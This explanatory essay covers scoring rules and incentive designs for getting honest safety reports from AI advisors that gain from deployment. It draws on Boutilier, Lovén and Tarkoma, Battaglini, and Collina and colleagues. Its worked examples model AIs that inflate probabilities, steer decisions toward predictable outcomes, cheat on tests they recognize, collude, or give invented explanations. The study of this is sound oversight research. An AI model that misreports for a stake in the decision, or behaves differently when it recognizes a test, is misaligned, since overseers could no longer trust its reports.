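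Finally, she can ask how wrong the rates would have to be to change her decision. She stops deploying on a report of "safe" when the true cheating rate exceeds about 28%. For its true rate to be that high, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to recognize 97% of the tests, Claude Fable 5.2 85%, and Gemini 4 Neon 71%. This calculation assumes that a model never cheats in tests it recognizes and cheats at its real-world rate in the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra has the most room for error, but it is also the one whose developer reported growing signs that it recognizes when it is being tested.

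## Paying an advisor that cares about the decision

So far the principal has taken the AI's incentives as given and tried to interpret its reports correctly. If she eventually learns whether a change was safe, she can also tie the AI's reward to the accuracy of its report.

### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose the AI reports a probability r that a change is safe. The principal later observes x, which is 1 if the change was safe and 0 if it wasn't. A scoring rule computes a payment from r and x. The rule is proper if the AI maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment.

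The most obvious formula isn't proper. If the principal pays the AI the probability it gave to what actually happened, an AI that believes 0.75 expects 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared error, is strictly proper. An AI that believes p and reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (p − r)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so misreporting lowers the advisor's expected payment by exactly (p − r)². Reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.75 lowers it by 0.0225. Small exaggerations have very little effect, since overstating by 0.05 lowers it by only 0.0025.

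Every proper rule has the same structure, which is the starting point for Boutilier's work on experts with a stake in the decision. Take any convex function G of the probability and pay

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

This is the height at x of the tangent to G at r. An AI that believes p therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the AI does best by reporting p, which selects the tangent that touches the curve at p. Any other report r lowers its expected score by the gap at p between the curve and the tangent at r. With G(p) = p², the gap is (p − r)², and the rule is the Brier score plus an amount that the report can't affect.

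The argument also works in reverse. Under any scoring rule, the AI's expected payment from each report is a straight line when plotted against its belief. The highest expected payment available at each belief lies on the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex. If the rule is proper, honest reporting reaches that edge at every belief, so the edge is the G in the formula.

A misreport reduces the AI's expected payment more where G curves more sharply. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability the AI gave to what happened. Its G curves so sharply near 0 and 1 that an AI suffers an infinite loss if it reports certainty and is wrong.

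### How a stake in the decision breaks the score

Suppose the AI also gains the equivalent of 0.01 Brier points from each deployment. If the principal deploys whenever the report is at least 0.8, an AI that believes 0.75 loses 0.0025 in expected score by reporting 0.8, but gains 0.01 from the deployment. It inflates its report for every belief between 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.7 the expected loss reaches 0.01, which cancels the gain.

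In the earlier cheap-talk example, the AI's beliefs were uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1, and the principal would have gained 0.125 per change from honest reports. With this score and this stake she gets only 0.094, because she also deploys the changes the AI considers 70–80% safe. Without the score, which acts as a lying cost, she would get zero.

Boutilier's remedy is to design the payment around the stake. The AI's total gain is the payment plus whatever it gets from the decision, and it reports honestly if this total is a proper score. Let d(r) be the decision the principal takes after a report of r, and b(x, d) the AI's own benefit from decision d when the outcome is x. He proved that the payment, which he calls a compensation rule, makes honesty optimal exactly when it has the form

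C(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r) − b(x, d(r))

for some convex G. In the example, the principal pays the Brier score and deducts 0.01 for every deployment. The deduction cancels the AI's gain, so it has no reason to inflate. She can then deploy at a reported 0.8 and get the full 0.125.

She doesn't have to reveal her threshold. She can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the AI gains from her decision, as long as the AI can check afterward what she decided. If she used an ordinary proper score instead, hiding the threshold would weaken but not remove the AI's incentive to inflate its report.

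#### What compensation costs

An advisor that can refuse to take part may need more than a deduction. Suppose the AI's vendor decides whether to offer advice, and it gains 1 if a deployed change is safe and loses 1 if it isn't. The vendor would like to see every change deployed that has a probability above 0.5 of being safe. If it expects the principal to deploy such a change without advice, it gives up the expected gain from deployment by supplying an honest report that stops her.

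The principal can make participation worthwhile, whatever the vendor expects, by paying it the difference between what it would have got from its preferred decision and what it got from hers. After a report between 0.5 and 0.8, she doesn't deploy, but she pays the vendor 1 if the change would have been safe and charges it 1 if it wouldn't. After any other report, they agree on the decision, so she pays nothing. Honesty is then only weakly optimal, because an AI that puts the probability of safety at 0.6 does equally well with any report above 0.5. Adding a small Brier score to the payment makes honesty strictly optimal.

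Boutilier shows that no cheaper proper rule guarantees participation in this way. If the vendor's gains are in the same units as the principal's and beliefs are spread as before, these payments average 0.1125 per change, out of the 0.125 the advice is worth. Compensation therefore makes most sense when the advisor's stake is small compared with the principal's, when their interests mostly agree, or when she can require a report. She can usually require one from an AI system, unless its vendor refuses to sell.

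#### When the principal knows the stake only roughly

The deduction has to match the AI's actual benefit, which the principal will rarely know exactly. If she knows each of the AI's benefits to within a range of width δ, the AI can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limit falls to δ if she always deducts the same point in each range, such as the midpoint.

Limiting what the AI can gain also limits how far it will exaggerate, because exaggerating lowers its expected score. Under the Brier score, with midpoints, the report must lie within √δ of the AI's belief, which is 0.063 when δ is 0.004. The principal's payoff from deployment changes by 5 for each unit of probability, so a wrong decision lowers her expected payoff by at most about 0.32. The loss is usually much smaller, because misreports can change her decision only near 0.8, where she is almost indifferent. Boutilier suggests making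 G curve more sharply around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm, and saving on payments elsewhere.

### Raising the bar instead of paying

The principal may have no control over the AI's reward. A developer might have fixed the score during training, so the principal decides only which reports lead to deployment. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes this case. The AI receives a proper score and also values approval, and the principal commits in advance to an approval rule, which gives the probability of approval for each report.

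They prove that the best rule for the principal always conflicts with honest reporting. She wants to approve every change whose probability of being safe is above 0.8 and none below it. If her approval probability rose in a straight line with the report, the distortion would be easy to undo. For example, if she approved a report of r with probability r, the AI would add 0.005 to every report, and she could subtract it. But she would also approve half of the changes the AI considered 50% safe. A straight line that is zero for every report below 0.8 is zero everywhere, so it approves nothing. Any rule that sorts changes correctly therefore has to bend or jump somewhere, and some AIs gain by moving their reports across that point.

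She can sort changes correctly anyway if she sets the bar higher. The right bar is the report that an AI exactly at her break-even probability would be just indifferent to faking. Under the Brier score, the cost of faking a report of r from a belief of 0.8 is (r − 0.8)². Setting this equal to the value of approval gives

bar = break-even probability + √(value of approval)

or 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9.

| AI's belief | Cost of reporting 0.9 | What it reports | Approved? |
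|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 or 0.90 (indifferent) | Either |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | Yes |

An AI that believes 0.85 inflates its report and gets approval. One that believes 0.75 reports truthfully, because inflating would lose it 0.0225 to gain an approval worth 0.01. The principal approves exactly the changes she would approve if she could read the AI's beliefs, so she gets the full 0.125 per change even though every AI with a belief between 0.8 and 0.9 misreports.

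To set the bar, she needs the break-even probability, the scoring rule and the value of approval. She doesn't need to know how common safe changes are or how the AI's beliefs are distributed, which is unusual for a method of learning from an expert. With a logarithmic score instead, and approval still worth 0.01 in units of the score, the bar would be about 0.85.

#### Reading an inflated report

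With the bar at 0.9, the principal can take reports below 0.8 and above 0.9 at face value. She should never see a report between 0.8 and 0.9, because an AI whose belief is in that range always reports 0.9 instead. A report of exactly 0.9 means that the AI's belief was somewhere from 0.8 to 0.9. If beliefs are evenly spread over that range and already take her own evidence into account, her probability of safety should be 0.85.

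This correction makes no difference to the deployment decision, but it matters to anyone else who uses the reported probability. An insurer who took 0.9 literally would assume a failure risk of 10% when it was really 15%. Pooling several such reports wouldn't help, since they all err in the same direction. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore distinguish applications where the report only triggers an approval from those where somebody uses the probability itself. In the second kind, the user has to correct the reports or pay for honest ones. A charge of exactly 0.01 per approval would make the reports honest, as under Boutilier's rule, but it wouldn't improve the principal's decisions.

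#### When no bar is high enough

A report can't exceed 1, and an AI that believes 0.8 raises its expected Brier loss by only 0.04 if it reports 1 instead. If the AI values approval at more than that, some AIs with beliefs below 0.8 will also report 1, so no approval threshold sorts changes correctly.

The principal can then approve only some of the time. Suppose approval is worth 0.08 to the AI. If she considers only reports of 1 and approves half of them at random, the expected benefit of reporting 1 is 0.04, and again only AIs with beliefs above 0.8 are willing to do so. She deploys no bad changes but only half of the good ones, so her gain falls to 0.0625 per change. A logarithmic score avoids the problem because it penalizes a false claim of certainty infinitely. A developer could also give accuracy more weight relative to approval, which lowers the report required for approval and reduces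 how much AIs inflate their reports.

The principal doesn't need a sharp threshold either. In the example with approval worth 0.01, she could let the approval probability rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at 0.9, with the same outcome. A gentler slope would give AIs with beliefs just above 0.8 too little reason to raise their reports to 0.9. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when the slope is slightly below the required one, her loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so it stays very small.

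#### Getting the value of approval wrong

The most demanding assumption is that the principal knows what approval is worth to the AI. Moderate errors about this value do little harm in this example. If she keeps the bar at 0.9 but approval is worth 0.0225, the AI will raise its report by up to 0.15, and she will deploy changes with beliefs from 0.75 up. If approval is worth 0.0025, the AI will raise its report by only up to 0.05, and she will fail to deploy changes with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.85. In both cases she gets 0.117 per change instead of 0.125.

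She could also estimate the value of approval from the reports. Under this model, a bar at 0.9 leaves a gap in the reports just below it, and the gap's width is the square root of that value. If she sees many reports of 0.9 and none between 0.75 and 0.9, she should raise the bar to 0.95. This is much quicker than waiting for outcomes, since the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size Δ grows as 1/Δ². But the model covers only a single decision, and an AI that expected her to adjust the bar might accept some losses now to keep it low.

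### When the decision determines what she can observe

Boutilier's rules assume that the principal will learn the outcome whatever she decides, as she would with the weather. With software she often won't, because she can't observe whether a change she never deployed would have failed. Scoring the AI on accuracy can then give it a stake in the decision even if it had none before.

Suppose the principal has to install one of two patches and picks the one the AI rates safer. The AI believes that patch A is safe with probability 0.6 and patch B with probability 0.1. It earns 1 minus the squared error of its forecast for the installed patch. An honest forecast earns an expected 0.76 if she installs A and 0.91 if she installs B, because the AI is surer about B. To get the higher payment, the AI reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. She then installs B, which the AI believes is 90% likely to be unsafe,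 and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false because A is never installed.

This problem comes from the study of decision markets, in which experts forecast what would happen under each of several possible decisions. Boutilier credits Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with its first formal treatment. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash extended their work to more kinds of decision rule. In the Chen–Kash model, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes it, the expert reports the probability of each outcome under each action, and a rule fixed in advance turns the report into a probability of taking each action. A score is proper for that rule if an honest report maximizes the expert's expected score, with each action weighted by the probability the rule gives it. Lovén and Tarkoma summarize later work by Chen and colleagues, which showed that strict properness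 requires a rule that gives every action some chance of being taken.

The principal could install the AI's preferred patch with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, then divide the score by the probability of the patch she installed. The AI's expected payment becomes

0.95 × (score on one patch)/0.95 + 0.05 × (score on the other)/0.05

The probabilities cancel, so the AI's expected reward is the sum of its scores on both patches, as if she had tried each of them. It therefore gains nothing by influencing her choice. Scores built this way are called decision scoring rules, and *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses them to reward learning agents.

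In exchange, she has to install the worse patch 5% of the time. Installing B instead of A lowers her expected payoff by 2.5, so she loses an average of 0.125 per decision. A smaller chance would reduce this loss but make the payments more erratic, because she multiplies the score on the rarely chosen patch by 20 at 5% and by 100 at 1%. With software, she can often lose less by running a random sample of the rejected changes in an isolated test environment. Neither method cancels a stake the AI already had in deployment, so she would still need to deduct that separately.

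### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also affect the outcome. If the AI warns that a change will probably fail, engineers may add safeguards and the change may then succeed, so the warning will score badly. An AI rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer predictions that come true because people act on them. One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the principal might take, but then the AI can score better by steering her choice, as with the patches.

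*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) solves this without random decisions by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Suppose two AIs share the beliefs above about patches A and B, and the principal pays each its own score minus the other's. If the second AI is honest, the first AI's expected payment is at most zero, whichever patch she installs, because its forecast can't be more accurate than an honest one. The first AI gains nothing by steering her toward the more predictable patch, because that raises both scores equally.

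The principal also needs to prevent both AIs from lying about the patch she doesn't install. Suppose she installs whichever patch has the highest forecast from either AI. If both report 0.05 for A, either can switch to an honest 0.6. She then installs A, and the honest AI expects to beat the other by 0.55², or about 0.30, so the lie isn't stable.

The paper proves that only zero-sum competition of this kind lets a decision maker get honest forecasts and still take the best action every time. In toy experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes through their predictions, even where the environment rewarded it. In models that had already learned to do so, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more thoroughly than taking away the reward for it. But the scheme cancels only the incentive that the score creates. If both AIs also want a change deployed, they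 gain by overstating its safety, and competing on accuracy only adds a penalty for doing so.

### Paying for explanations

The principal may need more than probabilities, because she can't tell from them whether two advisors relied on the same evidence. Explanations would help her avoid counting shared evidence twice, but they take effort to write. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to pay advisors for explanations.

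In their model, experts speak one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. Suppose two equally good experts have evidence with a correlation of 0.5 once the truth is fixed. If they report only probabilities, their reports together shift the log-odds on average 1.33 times as much as one expert's would. If both also explain their evidence, the average shift is 1.5 times one expert's, because the second expert can tell which parts are new.

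A supervisor collects the reports and announces a probability after each one. The principal pays the supervisor by the logarithmic score and pays each expert according to how much the supervisor's score improves after that expert's report. These payments alone give experts no reason to explain their reports, because the supervisor would adopt an honest expert's probability with or without an explanation. The supervisor therefore has to commit beforehand to ignoring any report without one. If the principal also makes the payments large enough to cover the effort, honest probabilities with honest explanations are an equilibrium.

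The incentive for honest explanations is much weaker than the one for honest probabilities. An expert expects to lose money by misstating its probability, but loses nothing by giving a false explanation that fits its true probability. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert partly for the supervisor's later accuracy, since a false explanation would mislead later experts. Without that addition, the scheme could pay an AI for a fluent but invented justification of a correct probability. The scheme also assumes that the experts have no stake in the decision.

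### Advisors that dislike risk

All these rules assume an advisor that maximizes its expected payment. A risk-averse advisor may prefer a safer report to an honest one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who earns 100 times 1 minus the squared error. For an analyst who believes the project has a 0.75 chance of success, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will choose it over the honest report.

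If the principal knows how risk-averse the advisor is, she can adjust the payments so that their utility to the advisor, rather than the amount of money, is a proper score. Liu and Saona characterize all such payment rules for exponential utility, in which a payment z has utility −e^(−θz) and θ measures risk aversion.

If the principal doesn't know θ, she has to give up most of the information, because a rule that keeps honesty optimal for every θ can reveal only whether the advisor considers the event more likely than not. That is nearly useless to a principal who deploys at 0.8, since beliefs of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same payments. She can avoid this problem by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a better score means a higher chance of winning, a solution Liu and Saona attribute to Nicolas Lambert. The advisor's attitude to risk then no longer matters, because the only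 possible results are winning and losing.

Encouraging honesty and encouraging effort can also require different payments. Liu and Saona look for the rule that makes an advisor most willing to do research that takes effort when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. They find that it's enough to distinguish reports above the prior from reports below it. With a prior of 0.6, such a rule would give an AI good reason to investigate a change, but no positive reason to say whether its estimate was 0.65 or 0.95.

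### What a guarantee of honest reporting assumes

Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, applies scoring to an AI that reports a single number, M, for how much its information sharpens predictions compared with a public baseline. In his Gaussian example, an AI of type M predicts outcomes clustered M times as tightly around a center as the baseline does. Under a standard strictly proper rule, reporting the true M is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the distribution of AI types. In a two-dimensional version of this example, an AI with M = 2 that claims M = 3 loses about 9% of its expected score.

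The proof assumes that expected scores are finite and that different values of M imply different predictions, since otherwise no outcome could distinguish them. Lovén notes that the honesty result is classical. His new contribution concerns how strongly the score resists one kind of misreport. He finds a substantial safety margin when the scored outcome has two to four dimensions. At five dimensions, the margin exists only for some versions of the rule, and at six and seven it was missing for every version he sampled. Honesty remains optimal in every dimension, so lying isn't profitable even where the margin is missing.

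A third assumption, that the AI cares only about its expected score, matters more in practice. Lovén states that other incentives can break the result and leaves them out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that also gains from deployment.

### What payment means for an AI

Unlike a human forecaster, who can spend a bonus, a language model usually receives no payment when it gives advice. Its developer used scores only during training, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A proper score used this way guarantees honest reports only if training finds the policy with the highest expected score and the model keeps following that policy after scoring stops.

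Scoring can improve a model's forecasts. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to research 1,028 events and forecast each at several dates, with the Brier score as the main reward. On later events, its average Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of events for which its top choice was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Part of the gain came from better research, but the trained model also forecast better than the original when both read the same articles.

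The same study shows that a training method can easily undo the incentive for honest reporting that a proper score creates. GRPO, a common method, generates several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the division distorts the incentive because scores can vary more across forecasts under one outcome than under another, and outcomes with more variation then count for less.

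In the running example, suppose the right probability is 0.8 and the model's forecasts scatter closely around it. A small increase in the forecast improves the Brier score by 0.4 per unit if the change is safe and worsens it by 1.6 per unit if it isn't. The scores are therefore four times as spread out for unsafe changes, so dividing by the spread gives those changes a quarter of their proper weight relative to safe ones. This turns the correct odds of 4 into 16, and training pushes the model toward 0.94. A principal who deploys at 0.8 could then see a forecast of 0.94 for a change on which she only breaks even.

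Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division. The division made the probabilities less accurate under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, but the share of correct top choices stayed about the same. Models trained with it still ranked the outcomes well but had become overconfident. A customer who knew only that the developer had used a proper score, or who checked only the share of correct answers, would have missed this. She would find it by testing the model on cases with known outcomes, as she would for an honest but overconfident expert.

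It is harder to check whether a model still reports in the way the score rewards after training. The model may have learned to be accurate only on questions that look likely to be scored. This is the problem of recognized tests again, and a better scoring formula doesn't solve it. The principal can instead score a random sample of real decisions, chosen only after the AI has reported.

Training also changes what "the value of approval" means. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that if a learned reward model scores both accuracy and being allowed to act, the value of approval is the weight on being allowed to act relative to the weight on accuracy. A developer can lower this relative weight, but a customer usually can't see it and would have to infer it from the advisor's behavior, such as the gap below her bar.

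Unlike the AI, the vendor is paid, so the principal can apply these rules to the vendor's contract. If the vendor earns a fee for every change deployed, a flat fee would remove its stake in the decision, and a bonus based on the Brier score would give it a reason to train the AI for accuracy. But the vendor can pass this incentive on to the AI only through training, so the principal still needs to check what the AI learned.

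## Using several advisors with different interests

A principal needs outcomes to score an AI's forecasts, and she needs some idea of how large its stake in a decision is to cancel that stake. If she has neither, she can still consult several AIs with different interests. Each AI then has to consider what the others will report, which can make honesty its best choice even if all of them would like to mislead her.

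### Two advisors and one number

In the gradual-release example, the principal picks the share of customers who get a change in the first week, and the right share, s, lies between 0 and 1. A single AI that wants a share 0.12 above s can credibly tell her only whether s is above or below 0.26. Suppose she asks two such AIs at the same time, both know s exactly, and she always acts on the lower report. If one AI reports the truth, the other can't raise the share by exaggerating, and it doesn't want to lower it. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, in which she learns s exactly.

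*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) gives two reasons to distrust this equilibrium. First, if the AIs could agree beforehand to report s + 0.12, neither would have any reason to break the agreement. Second, the equilibrium fails if each AI occasionally misreads the evidence and reports a random share. When the reports differ, the principal knows that one is wrong but not which, so her best choice is about halfway between them. An AI can then overstate the share by 0.24 to raise her choice by 0.12. Battaglini proves that when the question is a single number, truthful reporting by both advisors can't survive such errors, however rare.

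Advisors with opposite biases can also reveal s in theory. Suppose one AI wants a share 0.12 too large and the other a share 0.12 too small. If their reports differ, say 0.7 and 0.5, the principal releases the change to nobody, which is bad for whichever of them lied. Threats like this can enforce honesty as long as the two biases add up to no more than half the scale. But she would carry out the threat only if she believed the right share was zero, and the reports give her no reason to believe that. Battaglini considers such equilibria a theoretical possibility and doesn't claim they are plausible.

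In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study two experts who speak one after the other, and find that no equilibrium reveals everything the experts know. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. AI debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AIs argue and a human picks the winner, relies on a similar hope that, as Collina and colleagues summarize it, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

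The case for choosing opposed advisors is weaker when the advisors are unsure of the facts. Valsecchi describes a model by David Austen-Smith (1993) in which two biased experts each have an imperfect signal about a yes-or-no question. Hearing them in sequence reveals more than hearing them simultaneously, but whether they are biased in the same direction makes little difference.

### Questions with more than one dimension

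Suppose the principal also has to decide how much monitoring to run during the release, and her loss is the sum of the squared errors in the two choices. One AI wants too large a share but agrees with her about monitoring, while another wants too much monitoring but agrees with her about the share. If she asks each AI only about the quantity on which it agrees with her, both will answer honestly.

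This also works when the biases overlap. Suppose the first AI wants the share to be 0.1 too large, and the second wants both the share and the monitoring level to be 0.1 too large. The principal asks the second AI for the right share and the first for the sum of the share and the monitoring level. She subtracts the second AI's answer from the first's to get the monitoring level. The first AI's answer can change only the monitoring level, where it has no bias. If the second AI overstates the share, the monitoring level falls by the same amount. The second AI does best to be honest because any gain from a larger share would be offset by the loss from a lower monitoring level.

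The general method is to ask each advisor a question whose answer can move the decision only at right angles to that advisor's bias. The published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) states that two advisors can generically reveal everything this way, however large their conflict of interest with the decision maker, as long as their biases point along different lines. Exactly opposite biases lie along the same line, so the method doesn't work with them, although they are the useful ones when the question is about a single number.

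This equilibrium is much more robust than the ones for a single number. The two reports never contradict each other, because each concerns a different quantity, so rare errors don't leave the principal unsure which AI to believe. With squared-error losses it also resists collusion, because even if both AIs prefer some other outcome, at least one would always gain by breaking an agreement to bring it about. The principal needs to know the direction of each AI's bias but not its size, which is less than she needs to know to correct a single AI's report.

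The construction assumes that the quantities can take any value, but a share has to lie between 0 and 1. If one AI reports a share of 0.6 and the other reports a sum of 0.3, the monitoring level would have to be negative. The principal must then choose something else, and her choice could give an AI an incentive to lie. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) re-examined whether full revelation can be achieved for more general sets of possible facts.

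A more serious problem is that real advisors have imperfect information. According to Valsecchi, Battaglini showed in 2004 that if experts' observations contain independent noise, full revelation is impossible, no matter how many experts there are or how many dimensions the question has. Suppose each AI's estimate of each quantity has an error variance of 0.01. If the principal could average two honest estimates of the share, she would reduce the variance to 0.005. But she can trust only one of the AIs about the share. If she also used the other AI's estimate, that AI could push the share in the direction it prefers. The advice she can trust is still valuable, but it leaves her with a variance of 0.01.

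### When the advisors' interests average out

Collina and colleagues, whose assumption that developers commit to a policy came up earlier, ask when competition among misaligned AIs is as good as having one aligned AI. They give a condition on the whole group. Let u(a, y) be the principal's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to U_k be the payoffs of k AIs. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state of the facts

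|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes within ε of the principal's, apart from a constant. No single AI's payoff has to be close to hers, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical AIs built by drug companies. Each AI's objective rewards the patient's recovery but adds a bonus for prescribing its own company's drugs. Since each drug has one manufacturer, every prescription gives the bonus to exactly one AI. If all the companies take part and the bonuses are equal, the average bonus is the same for every drug, so the AIs' average objective ranks prescriptions the same way the doctor's does.

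The bonus no longer cancels if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. With three companies that each value a sale at 0.3, the AIs on average prefer any drug to no drug by 0.1 more than the doctor does, and ε is 0.05. This error shrinks as more companies join, because each one favors only its own drug.

In the running example, the condition can hold even when one AI always wants deployment and the other never does, so that neither wants its advice to depend on safety.

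| | Safe change deployed | Unsafe change deployed | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| AI that favors deployment | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| AI that opposes deployment | −4 | −9 | 0 |
| Average of the two AIs | 1 | −4 | 0 |

The average matches the principal's payoffs exactly, so ε is 0. Suppose she tests both AIs and then uses only the one that serves her better. If both developers have their AIs pass every safe change and 37.5% of unsafe ones, she gains nothing, the AI that favors deployment gets 3.75 per change, and the AI that opposes it gets −3.75. The opposing AI's developer can do better by making its AI fully honest. The principal then selects that AI, which raises its payoff to −2.4 and lowers the other AI's to 3.6.

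The proof uses the same arithmetic. Whenever the principal would do better with an honest advisor, the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs would also be higher, so at least one developer would gain by offering that advisor. Therefore, in equilibrium she does at least as well as she would with an honest advisor. If the average matches her payoffs only to within ε, the error can be as large as ε in each of the two situations compared, so she may lose up to 2ε.

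#### Three versions of the result

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, which differ in how the principal uses the AIs.

| How she uses the AIs | What the theorem assumes besides the condition | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all of them and responds as well as possible | One perfectly aligned AI could show her the best action | At most 2ε less than with an aligned AI |
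| Talks to all of them, always states her honest estimates, and chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best | Her information and the AIs' are substitutes, so each is less useful to someone who already has the other | The best possible payoff, minus 2ε and further losses from estimation errors and imperfect choices |
| Tests all of them and uses only the best one | Nothing more | At most 2ε less than with an aligned AI |

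The middle theorem gives a very weak guarantee for conversations of realistic length. For a choice between two actions, it guarantees that the principal's estimates are within 0.1 of the right payoffs (on a 0-to-1 scale) with 95% probability only after about 120 trillion rounds. Conversations may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The last version is the most useful for a company choosing a vendor. It resembles ordinary procurement and assumes the least about what each side knows. But it assumes that the principal can measure how good each AI's policy is for her, and that the policy stays the same after she signs the contract.

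For a diverse market to help the principal much, developers also have to take their rivals into account when they train their AIs. In one of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defense attorney, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The average of the attorneys' interests matches the judge's, apart from scale. But suppose each attorney acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing informative, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney passes off half of the guilty defendants as innocent, which is just few enough that the judge acquits everyone the attorney calls innocent. The judge then decides correctly in two thirds of cases, no more often than if she had convicted everyone.

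#### How well real models meet the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AIs can be closer to a user than any single AI. Their first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "user" was GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge as an ordinary person would, and the 100 "AIs" were the same model with reworded versions of that prompt. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI.

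A second test repeated this with average human ratings from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The reduction was about 71% when the weights had to add up to 1, and 75% when they only had to be non-negative. A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to public opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. For the sampled respondents on four groups of topics, the best non-negative combination of models again came closer on average than the best single model.

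These tests support the idea behind the condition, but they measure something weaker. The theorems require the weighted average to be close for every action and state, whereas a low mean squared error allows a few large errors, possibly in the cases that matter most. Most of the simulated AIs were also variations on one model, and none had an incentive to influence anyone.

The researchers separately computed the equilibria of small games with up to six AIs in which the user picks the best one. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. Going from one AI to two usually improved the user's outcome significantly.

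### A bias that every model shares

Competition does not protect the principal if all the AIs are biased in the same direction. Suppose the AI that opposes deployment is replaced by one that favors it. Every weighted average of the two AIs' utilities for deployment is now 5 higher than the principal's. With the best choice of constant, ε is 2.5, and the theorem guarantees her only 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, far less than she would get by ignoring both AIs.

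The policy of passing 37.5% of unsafe changes is now an equilibrium. If either developer switched to honesty, its payoff would fall from 3.75 to 3.6. Full honesty is also an equilibrium, because neither developer could change the outcome by switching alone. But both developers prefer the first equilibrium, in which the principal gains nothing, and adding a hundred more AIs with the same interest wouldn't change that.

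Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold because developers aim for the user's interests and miss at random. If each AI's payoffs equal the user's on average and the errors are independent, a plain average of enough AIs' payoffs will be close to the user's. For two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 AIs to get within 0.1 with 95% probability. Language models share many of their honest errors, so independence is doubtful. The payoffs also won't equal the user's on average if all developers introduce the same bias, for example by training on ratings from people who like agreement. Averaging over more AIs won't remove that bias.

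In the MovieLens test, the plain average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI, which suggests that their errors didn't cancel out. A well-chosen weighting removed much of the error, so the AIs must have differed in useful ways, but the argument that random errors cancel out is about the plain average.

The principal can correct a shared lean toward deployment by adding one AI that leans the other way, even slightly. Suppose the new AI gets 0 from a safe deployment and −5 from an unsafe one. Weighting its payoffs by 5/6 and those of an AI that favors deployment by 1/6 reproduces the principal's payoffs exactly. When unsafe changes get through, the cautious AI gains by being honest, so the 37.5% policy is no longer an equilibrium. The principal might create such an interest by hiring a vendor that pays a penalty for every failed deployment. The vendor's having different incentives from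 the others matters more than its having a different model.

### Scoring reports when nobody checks the answer

To choose the AI that serves her best, the principal has to find out how good its advice is, and for some questions, such as whether a rejected change was safe, she may never learn the answer. Peer prediction lets her score an AI anyway, by how much its report helps to predict another AI's report:

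score = ln P(peer's report | AI's report) − ln P(peer's report)

A third party, the predictor, estimates the probability of the second AI's report before and after seeing the first AI's. Suppose each AI is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and 60% of changes are safe. Before seeing any report, the predictor puts the probability that the second AI will say "safe" at 0.58. If the first AI says "safe", this rises to 0.845. If the second AI also says "safe", the first AI scores ln(0.845/0.58), or about 0.38.

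| | Peer says "safe" | Peer says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| AI says "safe" | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| AI says "unsafe" | −1.00 | 0.63 |

An AI that finds a change unsafe expects an honest peer to say "unsafe" with probability 0.79, so it expects to score 0.28 if it reports honestly and −0.70 if it says "safe". Lying lowers its expected score by 0.98, so it will lie only if getting the change deployed is worth more than that to it. The principal can increase this loss by multiplying the scores. Tripling them raises it to 2.94.

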